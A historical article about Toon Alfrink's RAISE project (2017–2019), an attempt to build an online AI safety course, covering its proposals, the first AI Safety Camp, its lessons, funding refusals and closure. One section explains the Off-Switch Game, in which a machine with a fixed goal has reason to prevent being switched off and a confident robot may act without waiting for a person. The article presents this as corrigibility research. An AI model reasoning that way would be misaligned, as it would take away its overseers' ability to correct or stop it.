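# Toon Alfrink, RAISE and the attempt to build an AI safety course (2017–2019)

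## Dutch organizing, the 2017 proposal and the first AI Safety Camp

Toon Alfrink is a Dutch community organizer and the founder of Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE), an attempt to train AI safety researchers through an online course. He proposed it in June 2017 and ran it until June 2019. AI safety research is the study of how to build capable AI systems that do what people intend and that people can still correct or switch off. Very few people did it for a living in 2017. Some worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which studied idealized reasoning agents mathematically, and some at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford.

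Many newcomers to the field came through two communities, LessWrong and effective altruism (EA). LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning well. According to the EA Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI founded it in March 2009 and seeded it with his earlier blog posts. EA is a movement to direct charitable money and work to where they do the most good. Slate Star Codex's *Practically-A-Book Review* explained in 2018 that this takes a lot of research into how important various problems are and how well charities work. EA donors were also a main source of early AI safety funding. The two communities overlapped heavily, and Alfrink was active in both.

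### LessWrong Netherlands

Alfrink co-founded LessWrong Netherlands in 2016 and gave talks on EA and AI safety at festivals, fraternities and other venues. The group's meetups were small and practical. On 4 November 2016 the weekly roundup *New LW Meetup* (2016) listed Amsterdam among the cities whose groups were new or had not met for more than a year. Two days later members met at a coffee shop near Amstel station. According to the announcement, *Meetup #5*, "Toon and Tim" would teach techniques from the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organization that ran workshops on clearer thinking. For *Meetup #7* (2016), three weeks later, the group chose three LessWrong essays to discuss, and Alfrink was due to speak about the misconception that rationality and emotion are opposites.

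The topic in January 2017 was the mathematician Richard Hamming's habit of asking experts in other fields what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. *Meetup #9* asked members to apply the same questions to their own lives.

There is little public record of Alfrink's organizing after RAISE. While the project was still running, he also worked part time as a manager of the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave people working on EA projects free or cheap lodging. During the pandemic, once vaccines were available, he announced a meetup on Nonviolent Communication, a technique for resolving conflicts in conversation. He charged €10 at the door and wrote that he wanted to build a larger community and eventually make a living from organizing. It is unclear how far he got. The national group on LessWrong, *Rationality - NL*, lists events from 2022 to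 2024 and four organizers, none under Alfrink's name.

### The AASAA proposal

By Alfrink's account, RAISE came out of a 2017 brainstorm in which LessWrong Netherlands tried to work out what a serious attempt to help AI safety would look like. On 15 June he posted *Announcing AASAA* (2017) to LessWrong under the user name toonalfrink. AASAA stood for Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia.

He began by writing that AI safety had about 50 researchers and was "mostly talent-constrained", meaning that a lack of able people held it back more than a lack of money did. He thought the number of researchers should be drastically higher.

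Part of Alfrink's answer was that people who already wanted to join could not get in. He had spoken to many intelligent, motivated people who felt that AI was urgent and would have changed careers for it if they could. They had to learn each concept from the paper that introduced it, because nobody had distilled those papers into clear explanations that were quicker to learn from. Unless they were lucky, they had no one to answer questions. After years of this, they might still not be good enough to earn a salary or contribute anything useful. Alfrink compared the process to a pilgrimage that only someone with an unusual appetite for risk, or a perfect safety net, would set out on.

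He wanted it to feel more like the "It's a Small World" ride at Disneyland, with a tested route, signposts so that learners could measure their progress, and company so that the human instinct to conform would help them. He also wanted explanations good enough that learning would take little effort.

The other part concerned students who had never heard of the field. Alfrink observed that most researchers build their careers in academia and typically work for life on a topic that caught their interest as students. He had found AI safety very interesting himself and attributed its unpopularity to lack of exposure. He assumed that a sizable number of students would end up working in it if they encountered it early, and noted that somebody should check this assumption.

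The two were linked by a remark that the people then in AI safety were innovators, who tolerate risk and can manage without guidance or polish, and that they would be wrong to expect everyone else to be like that. On this view, more cautious people need supporting infrastructure, which universities have.

The plan had two phases. Volunteers would first distill the field into a massive open online course (MOOC), "Introduction to AI safety". They would then show the course to universities as a proof of concept and persuade them to teach the subject. Alfrink asked readers for volunteers and ideas, which he said the project lacked.

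The post convincingly describes how it felt to approach AI safety in 2017, and nobody in the comments disputed that description. Its argument for a course is incomplete, though. Alfrink named several obstacles: unclear papers, no one to ask, and no assurance of a job at the end. A MOOC deals well with the first and helps somewhat with the second, but it does nothing about the third, which most directly affects a cautious person with rent to pay.

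### Objections in the thread

One commenter asked for evidence that the field was mostly talent-constrained. The reply, evidently Alfrink's, was a long quotation from November 2015. According to the quotation, FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had raised large grants but might not find enough good researchers to fill their posts. Elon Musk had donated $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and the funder Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Other wealthy donors were willing to give but saw too few people to fund. Higher salaries would not help much, since the skills took years to acquire. Alfrink acknowledged that the quotation was old and asked readers to tell him if he should update his view.

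The commenter claimed no special insight, but guessed that the shortage might exist only at the very top. Plenty of people might be able to do a PhD in the area, since the open positions were apparently very competitive, an impression the commenter based on a single conversation.

One side relied on a passage that was a year and a half old, and the other on hearsay. The doubt was still reasonable and important, because if capable graduates were already competing for too few places, a course that produced more of them would mainly add to the competition. The 2015 passage also described a shortage of people ready to be hired as researchers, which is different from a shortage of beginners. Alfrink did not address its point that some funders were holding back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the research at all and wanted to see a demonstration first.

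A second dispute was about who should do the explaining. Alfrink had linked to an article on "research debt", the burden that badly explained research leaves for everyone who comes later, which he had found in MIRI's newsletter. One reader praised the article and said that people who excel at research usually don't excel at explaining. Another agreed that the problem was huge but said the best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained things part time, and suggested that MIRI might make its staff spend half their hours on it. "You can only light a torch from another torch," the commenter wrote. Someone answered that universities that make researchers teach also get teachers who hate teaching. The dispute mattered because AASAA depended on people outside research being able to explain it well. Most of its volunteers were not going to be AI safety researchers, but they would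 have to understand the papers and explain the ideas more clearly than the originals did.

Alfrink defended the university phase the least. When someone advised recruiting people who were still studying, or at most a few years out, instead of mid-career professionals, he agreed and admitted that the part about convincing academics was "still a bit vague". He didn't know how new fields become fashionable in academia and asked how one would even find out. For now the project would concentrate on the MOOC, which he thought valuable enough by itself. Another reader suggested a list of topics suitable for bachelor's and master's theses. Someone pointed to the research agendas already published, but according to a further comment on *Announcing AASAA*, an outsider can hardly tell which of those problems are small enough for a bachelor's thesis.

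Alfrink also acknowledged that the material varied in difficulty. Some of AI safety needed only algebra, some needed logic, machine learning or category theory, and some had no formal treatment yet. He expected to borrow a solution from other branches of applied mathematics that had the same problem.

### Away from the universities

By early 2018 the project had become Road to AI Safety Excellence, dropping academia from its name and mostly from its plan. Its LessWrong wiki page, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, reuses much of the 2017 post, and the revision history shows that Alfrink edited it repeatedly. The page changes the number of researchers to about 100 and identifies the frustrated would-be researchers as members of the LessWrong community. It keeps the passage on innovators and cautious people but omits the sentence saying that academia would provide the support.

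The team had decided to aim first at people who were "philosophically aligned". The reading list shows that this meant readers of Yudkowsky's essays, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Wait But Why, a popular blog that had run a long piece on superintelligence. They needed no persuading that advanced AI was dangerous. Getting academics to model a course on RAISE's "could be" the next step. The change was sensible for a volunteer group, since nobody knew how to reach the earlier audience and the new one was already reading LessWrong. But the 2017 argument for large numbers had depended on the students, who far outnumbered LessWrong's readers.

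Alfrink defended the choice in 2018, while asking LessWrong readers for money. A commenter asked why RAISE was helping EAs change careers when it could help computer science PhD students work on safety, and why it needed its own institutions when universities already existed. Alfrink replied with his own intuitions, since RAISE had no official view yet. He wrote that both approaches were valid, but that people outside academia might do even better work if given the means. He listed academia's failings but acknowledged that any institution might have them. He objected mainly to the effort it would take to fix them. He considered academia old, bureaucratic and full of entrenched interests, and thought that even a reformer who handled the politics well would make hardly any progress.

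Alfrink's argument against trying to reform universities is fair, but it doesn't really address the easier option the commenter had asked about. A PhD student who wants to write a thesis on AI safety needs a topic, some reading and a willing supervisor, and none of that requires the university to change.

In the same appeal, he recalled that the Dutch group had started from a feeling that academia was unfit to give AI safety the attention it deserved. This is hard to reconcile with his June 2017 post, in which he called academia a "giant unrelenting research machine" that the field was failing to use, and made converting it half of the plan. The group's members may have disagreed, or Alfrink may have been attributing his later opinion to the group's early days.

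A passage of the wiki page, headed "Becoming an AIS researcher in 2020" (AIS being AI safety), describes what he hoped to build. It follows an imaginary learner who reads the Wait But Why article, as hundreds of thousands of people had done. At the end she finds a link for people who want to work on the problem. It takes her to Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, where a series of articles covers the probability, game theory and computability theory that safety papers assume. Most students with a technical major can follow the series, and so can some gifted school leavers. When she finishes, a message congratulates her and directs her to the course.

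The planned course would cover technical subjects such as corrigibility (the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off) and broader ones such as preventing arms races. Software could grade the assignments, which would still give some idea of a student's ability. An occasional assignment would be an open research problem. A recruiter would use the answers to pick out the most promising students, and everyone who completed the course would get a certificate. Students would have company through local study groups. The page ended with the encouragement that if RAISE did all this well, it "might just double" the number of researchers.

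The scenario is attractive, but it mostly covers the early stages. It ends with a recruiter, after the learner has earned her certificate. By then she can read a safety paper, but she has never tried to write one, and it isn't clear who would employ her.

### The first AI Safety Camp

Other people were working on that later stage. In November 2017 Linda Linsefors, who had a PhD in theoretical physics and had been studying AI safety online for about a year, went to the EA Global conference in London to find researchers to work with. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College, overheard her describing it and wanted to know more. Then she met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, and the two set up a Facebook group and a sign-up form. Nandi Schoots,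 a Dutch data scientist, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, joined through the group, and the core team was complete within a week.

Their proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), appeared in February. Participants would suggest research questions, form small teams, prepare online and then meet in person to turn the work into draft papers. The topics were agent foundations (mathematical research on idealized reasoning agents), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. The camp would have no teachers, and the organizers would not try to convert skeptics. They wanted questions that a team could make progress on quickly and divide among its members, and they accepted that this favored small extensions of existing work over new approaches.

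The organizers had planned a small trial on Gran Canaria in April, in a holiday apartment for twelve, with the main camp to follow in July. After 32 people applied, most of them strong candidates, they booked a whole hostel and ran the full camp in April instead. They accepted 25 applicants, four of whom could not come, and divided the rest into five teams. The teams prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days together on the island. They spent most of the program on research, with sessions in between to help teams that were stuck. Two experienced workshop mentors were available to help with personal problems.

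The camp cost €11,572, or roughly €550 per participant, excluding some items that the organizers paid for themselves. MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the EA Hotel's founder Greg Colbourn and two members of the Linsefors family funded it.

The organizers reviewed the results after about a month. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had agreed to fund the team on bounded rationality. Another team was writing a paper, and a third had published a blog post and was contributing code to a public set of safety tests. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. The organizers had hoped that three participants would find funding or a research post within a year, and they already counted that goal as met. These are good results for the price, but many participants were already junior researchers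 or had already decided to work on AI safety, so some would presumably have entered the field anyway.

The camp also bears on the question Alfrink's commenter had raised about talent. The organizers had far more good applicants than beds, at least at first, but they had trouble getting time from senior researchers, many of whom were slow to answer requests for advice. In this small sample, willing newcomers were easier to find than people to supervise them.

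The camp has continued long after RAISE ended. At the start of 2025 it was on its tenth edition, and its organizers, who still included Ellen, were asking donors to fund an eleventh.

Alfrink's connection with the camp was indirect. Neither the proposal nor the organizers' later account names him among the people who ran it. The two projects mainly shared personnel. Ellen oversaw planning for the RAISE team while he was organizing the camp, and Schoots belonged to RAISE's study group and worked on its reinforcement learning material. RAISE also took job applications at an aisafety.camp email address, but the camp's organizers used a different domain in 2018, so the address makes the tie look closer than it was. In their proposal, the organizers called the camp a "natural complement" to projects such as RAISE, which would teach people the foundations, with a research camp as a possible next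 step.

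## How RAISE designed and built its course, 2017 to early 2019

RAISE started with one unit of the course, on corrigibility. It planned to learn from this unit how to make lessons, then use the same method for the rest of AI safety. In the comments on its 2018 fundraising post, RAISE listed nine papers on or near the subject. The oldest was Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, in which he argued that most goals give a machine a reason to preserve itself. The team wanted to turn these papers into short filmed lectures with exercises in between.

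### From paper to screen

According to the edit history of LessWrong's wiki page on RAISE, the original plan was for a lecturer to explain the material on camera to a small class, in pieces of three to six minutes. After each piece, the listeners would rate how well they had followed, from 1 ("Wtf?") to 5 (comfortable explaining it in front of a class). If the ratings were poor, the lecturer would try again. The team wanted everyone to reach at least 3 from the lecture alone and 4 after the exercises. It held at least one such meeting and found that the second attempt was always better than the first.

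By the end of January 2018 the team had dropped the class. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had agreed to give the lectures, and a weekly study group would prepare them. Its members summarized the papers and combined the summaries into mind maps (tree diagrams of the subject). They used the maps to decide which videos to make, and drafted a script for each. A content developer then went over the draft with Miles, who changed it to his liking and filmed it in front of a lightboard, a transparent board that lets a lecturer write while facing the camera. Alfrink went to London to help him build the lightboard.

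The finished clips went back to the study group, whose members wrote exercises for each one and tried out one another's exercises. The team then put a selection of the exercises into the course. RAISE published the lessons on a platform for teaching statistics, then called I Hate Statistics and later Grasple. The platform's owners were effective altruists and let RAISE use it for free.

The team decided against following the structure of the existing papers, although this would have saved time. It had tried this in an early version, but it thought that people who rebuild an explanation from scratch find shortcuts that the original lacks. This is a reasonable view of teaching, but it demands a lot of whoever does the rebuilding. According to LessWrong's wiki page, study group members needed no technical understanding and only four hours a week. The content developer's job, which was vacant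 on 31 January 2018, carried responsibility for the quality of the material and required a near-complete understanding and two full days a week.

By the time of the fundraising post, the group had produced nine summaries, four mind maps, twelve lecture scripts and four recorded presentations of papers. It had also finished one prototype lesson. When a reader asked to see the rest, Alfrink linked to it and added that he hadn't read all of it and didn't necessarily endorse the quality of every piece.

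### The Off-Switch Game

The prototype lesson introduced *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. The paper examines when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper proposes making the machine pursue what a person wants while leaving it unsure what that is.

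In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
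|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is much better than the alternatives, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot waits because the person's decision shows whether the action is good, so it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the best alternative and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

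The 6 in the table depends on the person knowing what the action is worth and deciding correctly. If she makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8, or 3.2. If she is wrong more than three times in seven, the robot does better by switching itself off.

A confident robot has much less reason to wait for a person's decision. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once now averages 9.7 and waiting for an infallible person averages 9.9, so waiting isn't worthwhile if the person errs more than about 2 percent of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is confident but wrong would reason the same way, which is less reassuring.

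Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, since a robot that has no idea what people want is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the game to players who see only part of the situation.

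The paper was a sensible choice for a first lesson because its central argument needs only school-level probability and software can check a student's answers. One reader of the fundraising post had a higher opinion of RAISE after trying the lesson, which they called a decent introduction to the paper.

### What volunteers could manage

RAISE acknowledged in its fundraising post that the work was going slowly. Volunteers each gave about four hours a week, and at that pace the prototype lesson had taken roughly three months. Later lessons would probably go faster, since the team had worked out its process and had already done about 60 percent of the work on six or seven of them. Even so, RAISE expected to need about six months to finish corrigibility and more than five years to cover all of AI safety. It wanted to finish each unit in at most three months and the entire course in at most two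 years.

The wiki page listed thirteen people in the study group in January 2018. If each had worked four hours a week, the total would have been 52 hours, not much more than one full-time job, and thirteen people take far more organizing than one. Many also left, so the team kept having to train replacements. It couldn't plan far ahead because it didn't know who would attend, and it needed time to find out whether a new member's work was good. Alfrink later wrote in the *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) that more than 80 people had signed up to volunteer, but most did not show up consistently.

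Five years was also too long for a subject so new. Eight of the nine corrigibility papers dated from 2015 or later, so the team would have had to rewrite the first units before reaching the last ones.

RAISE therefore asked for money to pay people. Its first target was $30,000 for the coming year, which would cover a content developer two days a week, a software developer one day a week, and some pay for Miles and one of the managers, with $2,400 left for other costs. A second $30,000 would pay the management team for the equivalent of three days a week, an animator for one day, and each of the two developers for an extra day. Together the targets come to about 1.8 full-time posts, or roughly $31,000 a post before paying Miles. RAISE thought it could use well over $200,000 before extra money began to achieve less.

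Alfrink wrote that "the ultimate vision of RAISE isn't a course, it's a campus." He suggested an online hub for study groups, an agency that would measure people's talent for AI safety research, and free accommodation at the EA Hotel for the best students.

The post ended with a pep talk, which had also appeared on the wiki page. Alfrink assured readers that the work wasn't hard, since one person at a university often puts a course together in weeks, though his own figures suggested otherwise. A lecturer can work that fast because she knows the subject and usually has a textbook, while RAISE's volunteers were still learning the subject and had to write the textbook too. In the comments on the post-mortem, Alfrink acknowledged that he had been naive about this. He had once been a student assistant to a professor who planned a whole course the day before it started, but that course already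 had a syllabus and covered a well-understood topic.

In a separate appeal, RAISE asked experts in machine learning safety or agent foundations to suggest sections for their part of the course and papers to base them on. Because it recognized that these experts had very little time, it asked only for this high-level advice, though they were welcome to comment on scripts before filming. According to the post-mortem, the researchers it asked about topics readily gave helpful advice. Advice on topics would help the team choose what to teach, but it would not catch mistakes in the scripts.

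### The prerequisites track

RAISE took on a second course before anyone had finished the corrigibility unit. Toon, Veerle and colleagues announced it in spring 2018 in *Soon*, a post signed with the team's first names. They wanted a path into AI safety that any high-school graduate could follow, and found that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built much of one in 2015 and then abandoned it. The two agreed to revive it and brought at least twenty weeks of material. When a reader of the appeal to experts asked how the two courses were related, a team member replied that RAISE was working on both at once because the prerequisites track "was too good to pass up".

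Each level of the track assigned textbook sections to read and exercises to check that students had understood them. RAISE aimed to teach 80 percent of the relevant concepts of a bachelor's degree with 20 percent of the material. It had promised a new level every Friday from 4 May, but by the time it published *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1* it had slowed to one every two weeks to avoid cutting corners. The closing exercises of that level, meant to let students who knew the subject skip the reading, weren't finished.

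The full curriculum, which RAISE published in July 2019, has 20 levels, and the team had put 13 of them online. It starts with basic logic and set theory, then covers Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers, and the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every possible program. The last level covers Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and cannot prove its own consistency. The curriculum includes them because an AI that reasoned by formal proof would run into the same limits.

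That is a concern of agent foundations, the kind of research MIRI did. A reader asked whether the track would also serve people interested in the work of OpenAI or DeepMind. One of the curriculum's creators replied that his training was purely in the foundations of mathematics, so MIRI's approach was the natural place to start. He planned to add machine learning, which he was studying.

Other readers defended the narrower course. One argued that machine learning was an established field with plenty of teaching material, and that RAISE would do better to do one thing well. Another pointed out that logic and computability had plenty of textbooks too. This reader said both branches lacked a guide to using this background to ask good questions about safety, and the track didn't seem to be attempting one. The same reader thought an undergraduate mathematics degree was plausibly enough for agent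 foundations, but agreed that a curated reading list could help professionals who were no longer at university. The curriculum's creator said this was roughly his intention. He compared the existing literature to a map of a whole mountain range, and wanted to show people the easiest trails up from wherever they were starting.

This seems a fair defense of a reading list, but it is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which had told students that the full track should prepare them for "most of the work in AI Safety". By July 2019 RAISE described the material as useful for agent foundations but not for machine learning, and had never extended it to other topics.

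The team published seven levels in about four months, then stopped in August 2018 to revise them. As RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* explained in early 2019, students using the original lessons had to go back to the textbook for problems, which often had no solutions. The new versions included both the problems and their solutions, and made the extra practice optional. The team also split up level 1, which had 45 pages of reading and could take a beginner ten hours. It added two new levels, on proof by induction and on the abacus machine, a model of computation that is easier to program than Turing's. The changes improved the course for students but took about half a year.

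### The EA Hotel and the first release

In its first year RAISE could pay for about one full-time worker, at a low wage. It never had more than two months of funding in hand. Alfrink spent nearly all his time on fundraising and other overhead, so he couldn't review much of what the others wrote.

About a year in, the project moved to the EA Hotel and set up a content team there. The team grew to the equivalent of about four full-time staff, and production sped up sharply. The hotel made this affordable. In a fundraising post, it reported spending around £66,500 by the end of March 2019 to host residents for a total of some 4,000 days, or about £17 per person per day. At that rate, hosting four people cost roughly £2,000 a month, before any wages. The hotel also reported that RAISE had made nearly all of its online course there.

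The new team had far more hours than the volunteers but was still learning the subject. In January 2019 the EA Hotel described Davide Zagami, who led RAISE's content development, as a computer engineering graduate teaching himself AI safety. Hoagy Cunningham had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and was learning mathematics, neuroscience and computer science on his own. But Linda Linsefors, who had helped start the AI Safety Camp, had some expertise and lived with most of the team. According to a later EA Hotel fundraising post, she gave them detailed feedback on the course.

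On 26 February 2019 RAISE announced its "MVP", or minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product worth giving to users. It consisted of two series of lessons, one on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and one on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Students would need about a day a week for each. The team also asked for volunteers to test the lessons and be interviewed about where they got confused.

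The release did not include corrigibility. Volunteers had worked on a unit about it during the project's first year, and RAISE still listed it among the topics of its main course in early 2019, but the unit never became a finished series.

The IDA lessons came out in batches on Thursdays in March. Cunningham had adapted them from a series of posts by Paul Christiano, so the team did not have to condense a set of papers. Christiano's proposal begins with a person who has several copies of a weak AI assistant. In the amplification step, she divides a hard question among them, which lets her answer it better than she or any one assistant could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to imitate this slow process. The person then repeats the process with copies of the new model. The hope is that the system becomes more capable while staying under human guidance.

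### Inferring what people want

RAISE did more of the work on the IRL series itself, distilling it from a set of papers. The team published the eight lessons between 4 March and 22 April, almost exactly on schedule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each situation is, and the machine learns the behavior that earns the most. In IRL, the machine tries to infer the reward from someone's behavior.

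RAISE devoted the first lesson to the problem of degeneracy, which is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, so behavior alone can't reveal what a person's reward is. If a woman owns a bicycle but takes the tram to work every morning, an observer would guess that she values the tram more. But if her reward is zero for everything, every choice earns a total of zero, so taking the tram is optimal, and so is cycling or staying in bed. In symbols, a behavior π is optimal for a reward R if its expected total V(π) is at least V(π′) for every alternative π′, and when R is zero everywhere, both totals are always zero.

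Less silly explanations are that she may like trams, dislike rain, or find the hill too steep. All of them predict that she would take the tram on a wet Monday, but they don't all predict the same choice on a dry one, so a machine planning her journey would need the right explanation.

The next lessons covered ways around the problem. One is to watch the same person in several settings, such as on dry days or in a flat city. This rules out many candidate rewards, but a reward of zero is consistent with any behavior in every setting, so the observer has to exclude it by assumption.

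Another way is feature matching. The machine describes each journey by a few numbers, such as its cost and the minutes spent in the rain, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If its journeys match hers on average in each number, it earns the same reward as she does whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to learn them. RAISE also provided supplementary lessons for this lesson on describing situations numerically and on support vector machines, a standard method of classifying data (*IRL 3/8*, 2019).

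The fourth lesson covered maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL. In the maximum entropy approach, the machine assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If the reward were zero, a person would be equally likely to take the tram or the bicycle each morning, and the chance of twenty tram rides in a row would be about one in a million. Seeing twenty in a row would therefore give the machine evidence against a reward of zero, which it would not have without this assumption.

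The evidence about what the woman on the tram wants is only as good as the assumption about how she chooses. Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) contrasted the well-known ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the harder case of a person whose degree of rationality is unknown. Watching the woman for longer doesn't settle whether she loves trams and chooses well or hates them and chooses badly.

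The series then covered machines that ask people questions and, in its seventh lesson, cooperative IRL, in which a person and a machine act together but only the person knows the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had set up the Off-Switch Game as a cooperative IRL problem, so the series also led students to the subject of the 2018 prototype.

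## The trial, the refused funding and the closure in 2019

By March 2019 RAISE had lessons it could show to funders, but it still had only enough money to continue for two months at most. Alfrink had hoped that releasing the lessons would fix this. He recalled in the *RAISE post-mortem* that the best way to get funding had seemed to be to build a good course and let funders see it. After the release, however, it was much harder for him to dismiss a refusal as a judgment on something unfinished.

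Some of the earlier money had come from a couple of prominent AI safety organizations that thought the project might be very valuable. RAISE later said the pressure to produce quick results may have been healthy, but that it had also made long-term decisions very difficult and led to sacrifices the team didn't want to make.

### Too few people to judge projects

On 9 March, Alfrink published *EA is vetting constrained*, an EA Forum post with his theory about why young projects struggled for money. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) lists the post under his name. Effective altruism had billions of dollars and many talented people who couldn't find work in it. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organizations would gladly use the money to employ those people, and he knew at least five of the founders.

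He thought this might not be happening because grantmakers considered the new organizations not good enough, or because they had too few staff to find out. He suspected it was some of both, but most of his evidence concerned the second. One startup had reached the interview stage with a funder, which then rejected it, saying that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied on references. Another had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still hadn't answered. Alfrink did not say whether RAISE was either of these startups.

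A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for projects that support effective altruism itself, disagreed, speaking only for that fund. The fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on them. It had funded about a quarter, and about half had clearly fallen short. The manager thought the fund lacked good projects and mentors for them more than it lacked time to judge them.

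### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which distributes EA donors' money to work on the long-term future, was then deciding on its first grants of 2019. After taking applications for about a month, it unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, so it reopened applications for two more weeks. The fund gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, according to its report on the round, *April 2019* (2019). A total of $250,000 went to three established organizations (MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put alignment ideas into practice). The other $625,150 went to 18 individuals and smaller projects. These were largely the kind of applicants Alfrink thought grantmakers were neglecting, but RAISE was not among them.

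Fund manager Oliver Habryka mentioned RAISE in the report when he explained a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, RAISE's lecturer. In the previous round, Miles had asked for money to make videos for RAISE. Habryka wrote that he was "skeptical of the product RAISE is currently trying to develop" and that Miles would do better to make his own videos and help other organizations. He praised Miles's explanations as simple and accurate, and called him the first skilled person in the community to work on video full time. The grant left Miles free to continue with RAISE if he thought that was the best use of his time.

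The fund did support another project for newcomers, giving Johannes Heidecke $25,000 for the third AI Safety Camp, near Madrid. The camp's application contained much the same argument about frustrated newcomers that Alfrink had made in 2017. Habryka had heard good things from past participants but wasn't sure he had seen significant results. He also worried about personal conflicts at a long residential event, but still considered the camp a good bet for the price.

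Habryka's reasons for another grant suggest that he probably saw RAISE's prerequisites track, which put the mathematics first, as a delay. Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student, received $30,000 to work on corrigibility and related problems. Habryka admired him for starting on important problems long before he had "comprehensively" studied the mathematics that people often call the foundation of the field.

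The report also gives Alfrink's theory some support. Habryka wrote that he would have looked further into one $10,000 grant if he'd had even slightly more time, and he approved another without a detailed assessment because funders he trusted had already investigated it. Time to judge projects was clearly scarce, but that doesn't seem to explain why RAISE was refused funding, since Habryka had considered its product and thought it was the wrong one.

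Alfrink did not say exactly when the LTFF refused RAISE funding. The post-mortem places the refusal after the release of the lessons on 26 February, and he mentioned it publicly on 3 June. The fund next invited applications on 10 June, so it most likely turned RAISE down in the round it reported in early April. If so, it decided before RAISE had any results from its trial.

### The April trial

RAISE ran the trial in April and reported it on 3 June in *Our plan for 2019 2020 consulting for AI safety education*. The trial did not produce a positive result. RAISE blamed the design, saying that there were few participants and that their scores varied so much that any pattern would have been hard to see. The team also acknowledged that it should have tested people before the course, not only after it. RAISE published no scores and didn't say how many people took part.

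Such a trial can reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people take a course, ten others don't, and all twenty then sit a test marked out of 100. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, so roughly two thirds of people score within 20 points of their group's average. Even if the course has no effect, the difference between the two averages will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 9 points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. For the trial to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times that 9-point standard deviation, or 25 points.

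That would be a very large improvement. If the course really raised scores by 10 points, this trial would detect it only about one time in five. The other four times, the researchers would report no significant effect.

Testing people beforehand helps because much of the variation in final scores comes from what they already knew. If the earlier scores correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, adjusting for them reduces the standard deviation to 20 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 12 points. The trial can then reliably detect a difference of about 15 points, but it would still miss a true improvement of 10 points more than half the time. Detecting that reliably would take about 23 people per group with the earlier test and about 63 without it.

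RAISE was therefore right that its result was weak evidence about whether the lessons worked. But this left it with no evidence that they did, when it badly needed some.

The team said that an earlier test would arguably have been nearly impossible because a funder had given them one month. The test might take students an hour, but someone would have had to write it before they started, and RAISE was still publishing lessons in April. A month also left little time for learning, since a student studying the recommended one day a week would have had about four days of study before the final test.

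RAISE also realized that it knew very little about how much people used the course, mainly because the software couldn't yet provide the data. It wrote that if it continued the course, its first priority should be to find out how students were progressing.

### A year of consulting

The other refusal came from a major AI safety research organization that asked Alfrink not to name it. It had been funding RAISE as an experiment and declined to continue. He said this also happened after the release, but gave no date. The organization may have been the funder that set the one-month deadline, since a quick trial is a natural condition for experimental funding, but he didn't say so.

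The LTFF's refusal affected the team more because the fund did not seem short of money. Alfrink asked one of its grantmakers what version of RAISE they would fund. According to the June plan, the grantmaker said that improving the route into AI safety was important but hard, and that an online course was just the first idea that sounded good. The grantmaker added that it would be a lucky shot if the course worked, and that someone should think about the bigger picture first.

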